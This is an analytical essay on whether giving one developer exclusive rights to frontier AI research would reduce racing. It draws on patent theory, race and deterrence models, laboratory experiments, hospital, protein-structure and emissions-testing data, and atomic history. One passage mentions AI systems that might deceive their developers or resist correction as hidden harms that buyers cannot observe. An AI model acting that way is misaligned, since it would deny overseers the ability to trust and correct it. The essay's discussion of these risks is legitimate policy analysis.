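People usually defend patents as a reward for inventing. In *The Nature and Function of the Patent System* (1977), Kitch added that a patent also lets one owner manage the research that follows an invention. He used the word "prospect" for an opportunity to develop a known technological possibility, and compared it to a mineral claim in the American West, where whoever found signs of ore on public land got the sole right to dig there. Xerography, for example, was patentable in 1937, but no commercial copier appeared until 1950. During such a gap, the patent owner can coordinate the search for improvements. Without an owner, several firms may secretly do the same research and learn nothing from one another's failures.

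An exclusive right to do frontier AI research would be an enormous "prospect" in Kitch's sense. A sole developer could run its experiments in a sensible order and would not repeat a failed training run that a rival had kept quiet about. But Kitch argued that exclusive control increases the output from a given amount of research spending. A developer that wastes less makes more progress with the same chips, so his theory gives reason to expect orderly development, but not slow development.

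In 1968 the economist Yoram Barzel gave a reason why competing firms would invent sooner than a firm that owned the opportunity. In his model an invention has a fixed cost and demand for it grows over time. To use made-up numbers, suppose the cost is 100, the yearly income from the invention would grow by 2 percent a year, and money in the bank earns 5 percent. Competing firms invent as soon as the present value of the future income covers the cost, which happens when the yearly income reaches 3. A firm that owned the opportunity would wait about 25 years longer, until the yearly income reached 5, because until then it earns more by keeping its 100 in the bank.

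Barzel therefore suggested granting or auctioning the monopoly before anyone spends money on the research. But the owner in his model waits only because waiting is profitable. Once the yearly income passes 5, the owner invents at once, and AI systems that already sell well may be past that point. Abramowicz points out in *Patent Auctions*, a draft from about 2005, that Barzel also assumed that the inventor captures all the benefits to society. An AI developer neither captures all the benefits nor bears all the harm.

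### The race to win the claim

Barzel and Kitch describe what an owner does with an opportunity, but a patent goes to whoever files first. An application needs only a version that works, however badly, so each searcher has to file early or risk losing the patent to someone else. Critics of Kitch objected that an exclusive claim therefore moves the duplicated effort to the period before the patent.

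The objection is stronger for AI. Suppose a government announced that the company with the best model in two years would become the sole developer. During those two years, any company that fell slightly behind could lose its whole business. In Gan's formula for the racing hurdle, leaving the losers with nothing raises the hurdle for three labs from 8.3 to about 15.8 percent a month, which is enough to make them race at full speed. A government that wanted exclusivity to reduce racing would have to choose the developer without warning, or by some test other than capability.

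Duffy's (2004) defence of patent races, in *Rethinking the Prospect Theory of Patents*, does not apply to frontier AI. He argued that because patents expire, firms that race to file sooner also make their rights end sooner, which gives the public free use of the invention earlier. If the exclusive right to frontier AI research never expired, the public would get nothing in return for the race. If it did expire, rivals would return on a known date and start preparing before it. Advocates of a sole developer also want to avoid the early arrival of the technology, which Duffy counts as the benefit.

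In 1990, Robert Merges and Richard Nelson made the best-known case against broad early claims. They had "little faith in the imagination and willingness" of a single owner to develop a field as energetically as competitors would. They granted that rivalry wastes effort, but thought it still produced faster progress than control by one or a few organisations. Advocates of exclusivity can accept this, since they want slower progress in capability. But safety research is also a technology, and a single owner may develop it with as little energy or imagination as anything else.

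Winning a patent race does not seem to make firms slow their research. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, identified races in patent records and compared winners with losers. Races were common, especially in information technology, and winners did more follow-on research than losers, much of it close to what the patent covered. Most of these winners still had competitors selling other products, so the finding is weak evidence about a firm with no competitors. But it does count against the idea that an exclusive right over a technology removes the incentive to develop it further.

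### Choosing the sole developer by auction

Auctioning exclusive rights would remove the reason to race for them, because a developer would gain nothing by inventing first. Abramowicz considers auctions of exclusive rights to whole fields of research. The rights could go to the bidder offering the highest payment, the lowest price for customers, the shortest period of exclusivity or the largest commitment of research money. For AI, the last criterion would select the developer that promised to go fastest.

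A government could instead ask for bids in safety effort or in months of delay. Abramowicz's analysis suggests this might disappoint, because no single kind of bid covers everything the public wants, and a bidder can offer a lot on the measured item and do little about the rest. The fear with patents is that the winner will leave the technology unused, while a winning AI developer might spend the promised sum on safety staff and then ignore their advice.

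Choosing when to hold the auction is also hard. An early auction stops the race sooner, but officials have to define a field that barely exists and pick a developer on little evidence. Golden (2025), in *Patents' "Self-Consistency" Question*, finds support in patent-race theory for limiting how far a relatively minor invention can block later work, and an early award of all frontier research would block a great deal of work in return for very little. A late auction gives officials better evidence, but only after years of racing. Abramowicz concludes that ordinary patents are probably better than auctions in general, mainly because he doubts that governments would run the auctions well. He also proposes a milder version that sells a small number of firms the right to race. That would fit the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which having fewer developers may be safer even if more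 than one remains.

### Why a monopolist rests, and why it hurries

Once a developer is the sole one, one effect weakens its incentive to develop new products and another strengthens it. In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow described the replacement effect, in which a monopolist gains less from a new product than a newcomer would because the product takes sales from the monopolist's old one. In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery described pre-emption, in which a monopolist threatened by entry has a strong reason to get the new product first because it has more to lose than the entrant has to gain.

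In an invented example, a sole developer earns 60 from its present model and would earn 100 from a better one. If nobody else can build the better model, the sole developer gains only 40 by building it. If an outsider built it first, the outsider would earn 50, and the sole developer would keep 20 from customers who stayed with the old model. Coming second would therefore leave the sole developer 80 worse off than coming first, twice the 40 it stood to gain without a rival. The outsider stands to gain 50. The sole developer will therefore spend more on speed than the outsider, and more than it would have spent without the threat of entry.

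The replacement effect, which gives a monopolist less reason to develop products that would displace its own sales, supports exclusive control only while rivals are kept out. It is also weaker for the AI systems that cause most concern. A system that could do work no earlier model could do would bring in mostly new income and displace few existing sales, and a state project that sells nothing has no sales to protect. A sole developer still has reason to race to pre-empt any credible rival, and a foreign laboratory that it cannot inspect may seem credible even if its work is poor.

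### Releasing too early, and waiting for a rival to go first

The model by Choi and colleagues separates the effect of competition on release dates from a firm's other reasons to hurry. It compares what two competing firms do with what they would do if they chose their first release dates together to maximise joint profit. Each firm can release its system in the first period, or test it privately and release it in the second. A firm with the market to itself earns a profit of 1 per period from a safe system, while an unsafe one costs it L in liability. Early release reveals whether the system is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one.

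In an illustrative case, a system has a 40 percent chance of being unsafe, the liability is 2, and tests find every fault. Releasing in the first period then loses 0.2 on average (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2), and testing would have given the same information at no cost. Firms that acted together would wait. But a firm that releases first keeps most of the market later. If it keeps 80 percent, and there is a 48 percent chance that both systems are safe, the head start is worth 0.144. This is less than the loss of 0.2, so neither firm will release first alone. If the rival is releasing early anyway, the two firms split the first-period loss, and 0.144 is more than each firm's share of 0.1. Both waiting and both rushing are therefore stable, and fear that the rival will release first can lead both firms to rush, which leaves both worse off. If the first mover kept 95 percent of the market, its head start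 would be worth 0.216, and both firms would rush whatever they expected of each other.

This supports the first step of the argument for exclusivity, since one owner of both systems would have no reason to rush. In the opposite case, each firm waits to learn from the other's release. Suppose the two systems share all their faults, the chance that they are unsafe is 46 percent, tests catch three faults in four, and a first mover keeps 80 percent of the market. Competing firms then both wait, and competition has made them too slow by the standard of joint profit, because releasing at once would give them a joint profit of 0.16 and waiting gives them only 0.14.

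A sole developer would not release sooner in that example. By the same paper's formulas for a single firm, it would earn 0.31 by waiting and 0.16 by releasing at once, so it would wait too. The benchmark coordinates release dates but leaves each firm with its own private test result. If the shared fault exists, there is a 44 percent chance that at least one of the two tests misses it and that firm releases. A sole developer, with one system and one decision, would miss the fault only 25 percent of the time. Its advantage here comes from pooling what it knows, and competitors could get part of that advantage by sharing test results.

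### How far a developer goes before it stops

Release dates matter less if the danger arises during development. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that push a technology forward until each decides to stop for good. Every step raises profits but adds to the risk of a disaster that ends all profits, and the risk disappears once both firms have stopped. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, competing firms always push the technology at least as far as a monopolist would. They also push it no further than a firm would if it kept believing its rival was about to stop.

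The gap between the two limits varies widely. In one of the paper's examples, better technology lowers the firms' production costs. With one set of values, the chance of disaster before they stop is 23 percent for a firm whose rival never improves and at most 25 percent for two active rivals. In another example, where firms compete for shares of a growing prize, the corresponding figures are 44 and 78 percent. Exclusivity would therefore reduce the risk only slightly in the first industry but substantially in the second.

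The paper's monopolist is a firm whose rival still exists but never advances from its starting point. In the contest for shares, the monopolist keeps pulling ahead partly to take more of the prize from that rival, and it stops at a 44 percent risk of disaster. If it had the whole prize from the start, it would stop at 22 percent. So it may matter what the excluded companies are still allowed to do. If they keep selling their older models, the sole developer can win customers from them by advancing, so some commercial pressure would remain even after a ban on their research. But even with no competitor, the firm accepts the 22 percent risk because it weighs disaster only against its own profits.

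When news of a stop takes too long to reach the other firm, the model in *Racing to Ruin* has equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. A firm that stops first falls behind, and its rival's continued progress prolongs the danger. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, racing to disaster is the only equilibrium. A sole developer that suspected a secret project abroad would be in much the same position, even with a legal monopoly.

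*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that can pause and resume development, and works out how long progress can stay hidden before restraint fails. A firm that breaks away in secret gains a lead equal to the delay in detection multiplied by the difference between its top speed and the safe pace. If the safe pace is half the top speed, six months of secrecy give it a lead equal to three months of progress at full speed. At moderate levels of danger, restraint holds only up to a maximum delay. At high levels, firms hold back however long the delay, because a secret lead is not worth the added risk of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, inside the companies to shorten the delay. The same reasoning applies to a sole developer and those it excludes, except that the monitoring would have to cover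 the excluded groups.

### When cheating pays

The incentive to defect is simple enough to work through by hand. In an invented example, an excluded company or state considers doing frontier research in secret. If nobody detects it in time, it has a 0.2 chance of winning a prize worth 100. If somebody does, it loses 30 in penalties. Let d be the chance of detection. Cheating pays as long as

(1 − d) × 0.2 × 100 > d × 30

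which holds while d is below 40 percent.

If the sole developer slows down to do more safety work, the outsider has more time to catch up, and its chance of winning if undetected rises to 0.5. Its expected prize rises from 20 to 50, and cheating is worthwhile until the detection rate reaches 62.5 percent. If the sole developer stopped altogether and the outsider was sure to win by cheating, deterrence would require a detection rate of 77 percent. The caution that a sole developer was meant to allow therefore requires stronger enforcement.

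| Situation | Cheat's chance of winning if undetected | Loss if caught | Detection needed to deter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole developer keeps its pace | 0.2 | 30 | 40 |
| Sole developer slows down | 0.5 | 30 | 62.5 |
| Sole developer stops | 1 | 30 | 77 |
| Slows down, heavier penalty | 0.5 | 75 | 40 |
| Slows down, outsider also loses a share worth 45 | 0.5 | 75 | 40 |
| Slows down, the same share arrives six years later | 0.5 | 55 | 47 |

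The same arithmetic limits how much a sole developer can slow down. With a detection rate of 50 percent, it can slow down only until an outsider's chance of winning reaches 0.3. Beyond that point, outsiders have a reason to compete despite the law, and the developer has a reason to speed up again to pre-empt them. The limit depends on whichever outsider is most tempted to enter. Deterring a state that valued winning at 200 instead of 100 would require twice the penalty at the same detection rate.

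A defender of exclusivity could answer that a sole developer with a large enough lead can slow down without helping a cheat much. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how growing computing power affects agreements to hold back. In the model, a lead does give time to respond, because a cheat has to erase it first. That time is shorter if the cheat can do its own research instead of relying on what leaks from the leader. In every variant that leaves some time to respond, there is less of it after 24 months than at the start. A lead can therefore allow a cautious period, but a penalty and a detection rate that are high enough in the first year may be too low in the third.

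### Sharing the benefits with those left out

Heavier penalties would lower the threshold, but a state can refuse to pay them. Giving outsiders something to lose is more attractive. Under the MAGIC proposal, for example, member states would share the results of the consortium's research. If each outsider that obeys receives a share worth 45 and forfeits it if caught cheating, the loss from being caught rises from 30 to 75. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating against a slow sole developer then falls from 62.5 back to 40 percent. If an outsider that won the prize by cheating also lost its share, the figure would fall to 27 percent. Benefit-sharing can thus offset the whole effect of the slowdown in this example, but each outsider that has to be deterred must receive a share worth nearly half the prize.

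Caution also makes a promised share less attractive by delaying the benefits. A share worth 45 today is worth about 25 if it arrives in six years and the outsider discounts at 10 percent a year, so the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises back to 47 percent. The patient developer in Gan's model took about six years. The outsider also has to believe the promise. Once the sole developer has a system nobody else can match, it needs the outsiders' obedience less and may have no selfish reason to keep sharing. If an outsider thinks the promise has only an even chance of being kept, it values a share of 45 at 22.5, and the chance of detection needed is 49 percent.

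Money or cheap medicines may also be the wrong compensation for a state that fears military domination by whoever controls the sole developer, because neither would make it feel safer. Britain built its own bomb after the United States shut it out of atomic research in 1946. A state with this fear might accept a seat on the governing board, a veto over military uses or a copy of the finished system. A copy would protect it best, but it would also give more parties access to the most dangerous technology.

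Fear of disaster would deter some outsiders without any payment. If an outsider thought its undetected project had a one in five chance of causing a catastrophe in which it would lose 100, its expected gain from cheating would fall from 50 to 30, and a detection rate of 50 percent would be enough to deter it. But this fear would not deter outsiders that think the danger is small, and they are the most likely to cheat.

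Companies bound by a common rule are also tempted to cheat, but the numbers differ. They keep their customers and may continue frontier research at the permitted speed, so they already have something to lose without a scheme to pay them. But they also have the staff and machines to cheat well. If a bound company risked a penalty of 30 and a business worth 45, and had a 0.8 chance of winning if undetected, deterrence would take a detection rate of 52 percent. That is less than the 62.5 percent for an outsider with nothing to lose and more than the 40 percent for one with a generous share. Which arrangement is easier to enforce depends on whether exclusion removes the ability to do frontier research or only the permission.

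## Experiments and field data on how competition affects care

Experiments and field data, unlike formal models, show how people behave when someone else might finish first. Most of this evidence comes from students, biologists, hospitals and garages, and little of it compares having a rival with having none.

### An AI race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. Each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player with more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them.

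Players also earned a small income each round. If both played Safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both played Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If only one played Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. Only the winner risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

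These rules gave players a strong incentive to be slightly less careful than a careful rival, even when taking risks in every round would leave them much worse off. If the race lasts nine rounds, its expected length, and the maximum risk is 90 percent, two players who always play Safe tie and earn 59 points each. A player who plays Unsafe once against an opponent who always plays Safe wins by half a step, runs a 10 percent risk of a setback and expects about 99 points. Playing Unsafe in every round against the same opponent would bring only about 12.

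The 338 participants in the analysis chose Unsafe about 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and about 56 percent when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the prediction that players would choose Unsafe less often at 90 percent than at 60, but they did not. The second preregistered prediction, that people's general taste for risk would show in their choices, also failed. The difference between the 10 percent group and the others is statistically significant, but the researchers added that group only after the early results had departed from their model.

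They then looked for other explanations, so the findings that gave the paper its title are exploratory. The clearest is that players responded to each other. If the opponent had played Unsafe in the previous round, a player's odds of doing the same were about 2.3 times as high, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 70 percent. Players who began with an Unsafe move also had somewhat higher odds of playing Unsafe later, though the effect is only marginally significant in the fullest version of the analysis.

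The evidence that players take more risks when they fall behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter, and each step behind raised them by about a third. This effect is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out the player's first move. After a player's own Unsafe move, the published coefficients imply the opposite pattern, with each step ahead raising the odds of another Unsafe move by about a fifth. Perhaps some players who had got ahead by taking risks kept taking them.

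Even the evidence that players respond to their opponent's moves is uncertain. Fernández Domingos and Han's preplanned analysis allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that analysis, the effect of an opponent's Unsafe move is less than half as large and narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks anyway. The researchers describe their results as associations rather than proof that one move caused the next.

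The experiment's main limitation as evidence for exclusivity is that every participant had exactly one rival. Because nobody played alone or against several rivals, it only indirectly supports the idea that removing rivals relieves pressure. If people take risks because a rival has just done so, a player without a rival would not have that reason. But many participants chose Unsafe in the first round, before their opponent had done anything. The setback also hurt only the player who caused it, so the experiment did not include harm to others.

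Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who copy whichever simple strategies earn most. When selection is strong, players who always choose Unsafe do best at a maximum risk of 10 percent. At 60 percent, the best strategy is to start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90 percent it is to start with Safe and then copy. The last result resembles the mutual restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a large danger and a visible rival can keep two firms patient. However, the simulation fits the participants' choices best when it includes a lot of random behaviour, so it is weak evidence that people used these strategies.

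### Adding a rival, then more of them

*Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (2019) reports an earlier experiment that compared students playing alone with students facing a competitor. Tiokhin and Derex showed students grids of 25 black tiles, each tile hiding yellow or blue, and asked which colour was in the majority. A student could uncover one tile a second and guess at any time, gaining a point for a right answer and losing one for a wrong answer. Some students played alone for 20 minutes. Others played against the recorded performance of an earlier student, and earned nothing for a grid that the earlier student had solved correctly in less time.

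Students with a rival uncovered fewer tiles, and so gathered less evidence, and made more mistakes than students who played alone. A journal had reviewed the design before the experiment began, which left little room to choose a convenient result afterwards. The students who played alone were also under time pressure, because every extra second on one grid left less time for the next, so a rival made people hastier than a clock did.

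One defence of competition is that fear of losing makes people work harder, so quality does not suffer. Tiokhin and Derex tested this with a second pair of groups, who had to solve an arithmetic problem before uncovering each tile and so could gather evidence faster by working harder. They found no evidence of this effect, though the data were too inconclusive to rule it out.

This is the best experimental support for the first link in the argument for exclusivity. But it compares one rival with none, with a few dollars at stake, in a game where a wrong answer harms only the person who gives it. Reducing the number of rivals from many to a few may have a different effect. In a 2009 experiment by Stephen Garcia and Avishalom Tor, people tried to finish an easy quiz among the fastest fifth of a group. They finished sooner when they thought they had 10 competitors rather than 100, although their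 chance of success was the same in theory. In 2011, Kevin Boudreau, Nicola Lacetera and Karim Lakhani reported a related pattern in 9,661 software contests: each competitor put in less effort as the field grew. A larger field also had a better chance of producing an exceptional solution.

These results suggest that merging a crowded field into two close competitors might increase the pressure each one feels. They do not show that two AI developers would be more dangerous than ten, because people can work harder and faster without being careless. In Gan's model, the pressure falls steadily as the number of labs falls. But if people compete hardest against a few identifiable opponents, a partial merger could achieve little or even backfire, while a merger into a single developer might still help.

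### Do followers give up?

Economists have used laboratory patent races, in which players pay for progress and the first to reach the end wins, to test whether a long lead makes rivals stop trying. Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2001) tested a well-known model of such races and found little support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, and the race did not come to resemble a monopoly as the gap widened. A more recent experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found more evidence that falling behind discourages players, who invested most when level, somewhat less when leading and least when behind.

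The two experiments differ on how much a lead discourages rivals, and neither gives much reason to expect that a modest lead would make them drop out. The finding that evenly matched players invest most is worrying for frontier AI, where a few weeks of progress separated the leading companies in late 2026.

A developer that invests less is not necessarily more careful. Fernández Domingos and Han, reviewing earlier contest experiments, note that people often take greater risks when they have a low chance of winning or when the winner takes most of the reward. A developer that has fallen far behind could therefore cut its budget and still take a dangerous shortcut. In that case, a large lead would make the leader calmer but leave the followers with less to lose from taking risks.

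In the later patent-race experiment, players also invested more after a round in which they had benefited from knowledge that spilled over from their opponent. In Gan's model, by contrast, labs slow down if they all publish their findings immediately. The experiment does not refute the model, because its spillovers fell short of full publication, but it suggests that partial openness, as an alternative to exclusivity, could speed up a race.

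### Playing companies and governments

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and AI companies from both countries. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe 43 games that three of them ran between 2020 and 2024. Each turn, teams take up to two policy actions each and divide their research effort among projects, openly or in secret. The final stage is radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, a dice roll weighted by the safety work done so far usually decides whether it is safe.

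Company teams almost always raced each other when research was public. They spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but put most of their own research into capability until the last turns. In almost all games, the facilitator offered the deploying team the option to wait because of safety concerns, and no team took it. Some games included an earlier pause, and those often ended better.

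Some of the facilitators' observations favour a single project in each country. The facilitators concluded that nationalisation solved the coordination problem most effectively, especially when combined with an international agreement. But nationalisation also tended to occur when states were competing directly, which happened in a large minority of games. In those games, the race between companies had become a race between governments. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, at least one team with substantial research capacity usually defected. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

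In at least 10 games, more than half of the participants worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. Their refusal to wait is therefore hard to attribute to ignorance of the risks. But unlike the members of a real board, who would have their futures and families to consider, the players had nothing to lose if the dice went badly. The approaching end of the game also gave them a strong reason to take the risk and see what happened.

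The method has other weaknesses, most of which Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge. The three facilitators helped design the game, ruled on players' moves and interpreted the results. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They also wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so the design partly explains how often they raced. After a treaty, the facilitator could ask each team in private whether it wanted to defect, which may have given some players the idea.

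No version of the game had only one developer from the start, so it cannot test whether a sole developer would be more careful. The game is useful because players think of moves that a modeller might leave out. Gan's equations do not include a losing state attacking a data centre, but players repeatedly thought of this. That is a reason to consider such an attack when designing a national project, but it is little evidence of how likely one would be.

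### Scientists racing to publish

Field data avoid the artificial stakes of a game, but most industries do not record how carefully people worked. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, found an exception in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. To publish a structure, scientists have to deposit it in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores every structure on objective measures. These include how detailed the X-ray data are, how well the model fits data the scientist set aside for checking, and the share of implausible angles in the protein's backbone.

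The archive also let Hill and Stein identify which teams were competing. They counted a priority race when two teams had worked on identical or very similar proteins and the losing team had already deposited its structure by the time the winner's became public. The archive normally releases every deposit within a year, so a team that gave up after depositing still appears in the data. By this strict definition, about 7 percent of the 20,434 newly discovered structures in the main sample involved a race.

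Scientists decide how fast to work based on the rivals they expect, whether or not those rivals turn up. Hill and Stein therefore looked at what attracts rivals. They predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using facts known in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism and the number of earlier papers about the protein. They called this prediction the structure's potential, and compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

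The high-potential structures were about 60 percent more likely to be in a race. Scientists finished them more than two months sooner, against an average of about 21 months, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The time measure starts only when a team collects its X-ray data, so it leaves out the slow work of growing crystals. Among structures by the same lead scientist, the difference in quality shrinks to about 0.5 standard deviations but remains clear, while the difference in time is too small to distinguish from chance. The evidence that competition lowers quality is therefore stronger than the evidence that it speeds up work.

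Important proteins may be harder to solve, but that alone does not explain the results. Adjusting for the size of the molecule hardly changed them, though size is only one source of difficulty. Publicly funded structural-genomics groups, which aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible, provide a better check. They have much less to gain from being first, because only about 20 percent of their structures ever appear in a journal article, compared with more than 80 percent of other scientists' structures. If difficulty alone explained the results, quality would fall equally steeply in both groups as potential rises, but it falls less steeply in the structural-genomics groups.

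This comparison is especially useful for the argument about exclusivity because other teams could study the same proteins. These groups differed in having less at stake in being first. Their example suggests that the reward for being first causes much of the haste, and that an organisation can be careful among competitors if it does not depend on that reward. This fits the suggestion by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that a cautious public developer could make an industry safer by joining it. Giving one developer exclusive control would also remove the reward for being first, but it is a much more drastic change.

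Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers in several fields, randomly varying how much competition a hypothetical project faced. When researchers believed a project was very competitive, they expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks. Survey answers are weaker evidence than actual behavior, but these make an explanation specific to proteins less likely.

Scientists rush even when the winner doesn't take everything. In an earlier paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that teams that lost a priority race were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, though winners received more attention. If scientists cut corners for a prize of that size, AI companies might do so even in a market with room for several of them. To prevent this, plans to share the winnings among AI developers would have to leave very little extra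 for whoever came first.

In structural biology, later teams eventually recovered most of the quality lost to racing by solving the same proteins again. Repeating a structure costs about $120,000, and Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971 improving work whose quality racing had lowered. It would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down. If an AI system caused a catastrophe, there might be no later team to redo the work.

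### Where competition helped

Evidence from English hospitals is mixed. In the 1990s, National Health Service hospitals negotiated prices with local purchasers and competed for their contracts. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008) found that this competition increased deaths after heart attacks. Purchasers could easily see prices and waiting times but had little information about death rates. Hospitals in competitive areas shortened their waiting lists, while unmeasured aspects of care got worse.

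In a 2006 reform, the government set the price of each treatment and let patients choose their hospital, so hospitals could attract more patients only by offering something better. In *Death by Market Power* (2013), Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper compared areas where patients had several hospitals within reach with areas where they had few, before and after the reform. Deaths after heart attacks fell more where there was more competition, without an increase in costs. Heart-attack patients rarely choose their hospital, since an ambulance takes them to a nearby one, but their survival is a useful sign of how well a hospital works in general.

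This finding is some evidence against the idea that a developer without rivals will be more careful. The hospitals with the fewest competitors were in roughly the position of a sole developer, and they improved less. They did not face a race, since a patient gains nothing from going to the hospital that was first to offer an operation, but they also had no rival whose better results could embarrass them.

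The American telephone monopoly shows that exclusive control can slow invention. In 1956 the Bell System settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all of its almost 8,000 existing patents without charge. Watzinger, Fackler, Nagler and Schnitzer (2020) traced later inventions that built on those patents. Follow-on invention increased for many years, but only outside telecommunications. Opening the patents had no measurable effect within telecommunications, where Bell still controlled the equipment market and could keep competitors out.

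The result fits Merges and Nelson's argument that a field progresses more slowly under a single owner. In AI, the lost inventions could involve safety as well as capability. The Bell case is about how much people invented, not how carefully they worked, so it is much more relevant to the pace of development than to the risk at each step.

### Customers who want less care

Competition can also make firms careless when customers see exactly what they are buying. In New York, private garages test whether cars meet exhaust emissions limits. The driver pays for the test and wants to pass, while other people breathe the fumes. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby were more likely to pass a car, and more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed.

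The garages competed by being lenient, which drivers valued but which harmed everyone else. They were not racing to be first, and drivers had the information they needed. A single garage in each area would have had less reason to be lenient, since an angry driver could not have gone elsewhere. Emissions testing is thus one of the clearest cases in which fewer competitors would probably mean more care.

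### Visible quality and the prize for being first

These findings don't contradict each other, because competition affects care differently under different conditions. Much depends on whether the people choosing between competitors can observe quality before they choose, and whether they suffer from poor quality themselves. It also matters whether the prize goes to the first competitor to finish or to the one with the best result.

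| Field | What the people choosing could see | What competitors gained by | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Quality scores, once a structure was public | Publishing first | Lower quality |
| English hospitals, 1990s | Prices and waiting times | Being cheap and quick | More deaths after heart attacks |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Some information about quality, with prices fixed | Attracting patients | Fewer deaths after heart attacks |
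| Emissions tests | Whether the garage was lenient | Passing cars | More leniency |

Making quality visible is not enough to ensure that competition improves care. The Protein Data Bank measures quality unusually well, but its scores become available only after the first team has won. The hospital reform worked under better conditions, because hospitals could attract patients with better quality but not with lower prices, and there was no reward for finishing early. The emissions tests had a different problem, which was that the people choosing did not bear most of the harm.

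For some harms, frontier AI meets the conditions under which competition encourages care. A company that uses an AI system to write software will notice if the system deletes files, invents facts or leaks customer data. The company bears much of the damage, can test two systems side by side, and can change supplier within weeks. Competition should therefore encourage care about these faults, much as it did among English hospitals after 2006, and a sole developer would have less reason to fix them.

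Misuse is closer to the emissions case. If a system helps a customer with a cyberattack, the victims are other people. Even honest customers may prefer the model that refuses fewer requests, because strict safeguards sometimes block legitimate work. More competitors then give each developer a stronger reason to be lenient, and ordinary market pressure will not correct that leniency.

The harms that most motivate proposals for exclusivity are even harder to see. A buyer cannot tell from a few weeks of good service whether a system would deceive its developers or resist correction given the opportunity, and the developer may not know either. Careful testing for such behavior takes time and computing power, and buyers cannot see it as easily as they see a model's speed and price. The patient care that hospitals neglected in the 1990s was similarly hard to observe. If the failure were a catastrophe,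 customers could not punish the developer by switching to a competitor.

Competitions also differ in whether they reward the first or the best. In the present AI market, a company can arrive late with a better model and win customers, and the order of the leading companies changes often. This is closer to competition between hospitals than to the race to publish. But if a system could greatly speed up the research that produces its successor, a few months' head start might become permanent, and governments may value being first for military reasons regardless of the market. The reward for being first would then be largest when the most dangerous properties were also hardest to observe.

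The case for removing rivals is therefore strongest for catastrophic and hidden harms, and weakest for everyday failures that users can see. Tests that customers and regulators trust might provide some of the same benefit by revealing hidden qualities before a release. The New York garages suggest that such tests would need auditors the developer does not choose, because the garages grew lenient as inspectors when customers could go to another garage. An AI developer that picks and pays its own auditor would create the same problem. Exclusivity would not solve it, since an auditor whose only possible client was the sole developer would have even more to lose by failing that developer.

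## Two historical attempts to keep a field of research exclusive

Governments have sometimes tried to close a field of research to outsiders. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic weapons, and in 1946 it made their production a legal monopoly. For about 25 years after the Second World War, American and British intelligence agencies also had cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, almost to themselves. Outsiders eventually entered both fields, but at very different speeds and for different reasons.

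### A race with a rival that had dropped out

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, split the uranium atom, and within months many physicists saw that a bomb might be possible. European refugees working in America feared that Germany would build one first. Quist recounts in *Security Classification of Information* that they tried to hide their results long before any government asked them to. Leo Szilard of Columbia University began pressing colleagues to hold back papers on fission in February 1939. The effort failed that year, partly because of poor communication with the leading French group. By June 1940 a committee of scientists was reviewing such papers and sending the sensitive ones to only a few researchers. It promised to publish the withheld papers later under their original dates, so that their authors would still get credit for being first.

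One of the withheld papers showed that carbon absorbs few neutrons, which makes graphite suitable for sustaining a chain reaction in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Quist suggests that their programme might have gone differently if they had seen the American result. By withholding the paper, a small group of physicists may therefore have slowed a rival programme, though only because the German measurements were wrong.

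President Roosevelt decided in October 1941 to speed up work on the bomb, and the Army took over in 1942. General Leslie Groves, who ran what became the Manhattan Project, later sent a unit called Alsos into Europe behind the Allied armies to find out how far the Germans had got. In November 1944 its scientists read captured papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany, which did not have a working reactor, was not close to building a bomb.

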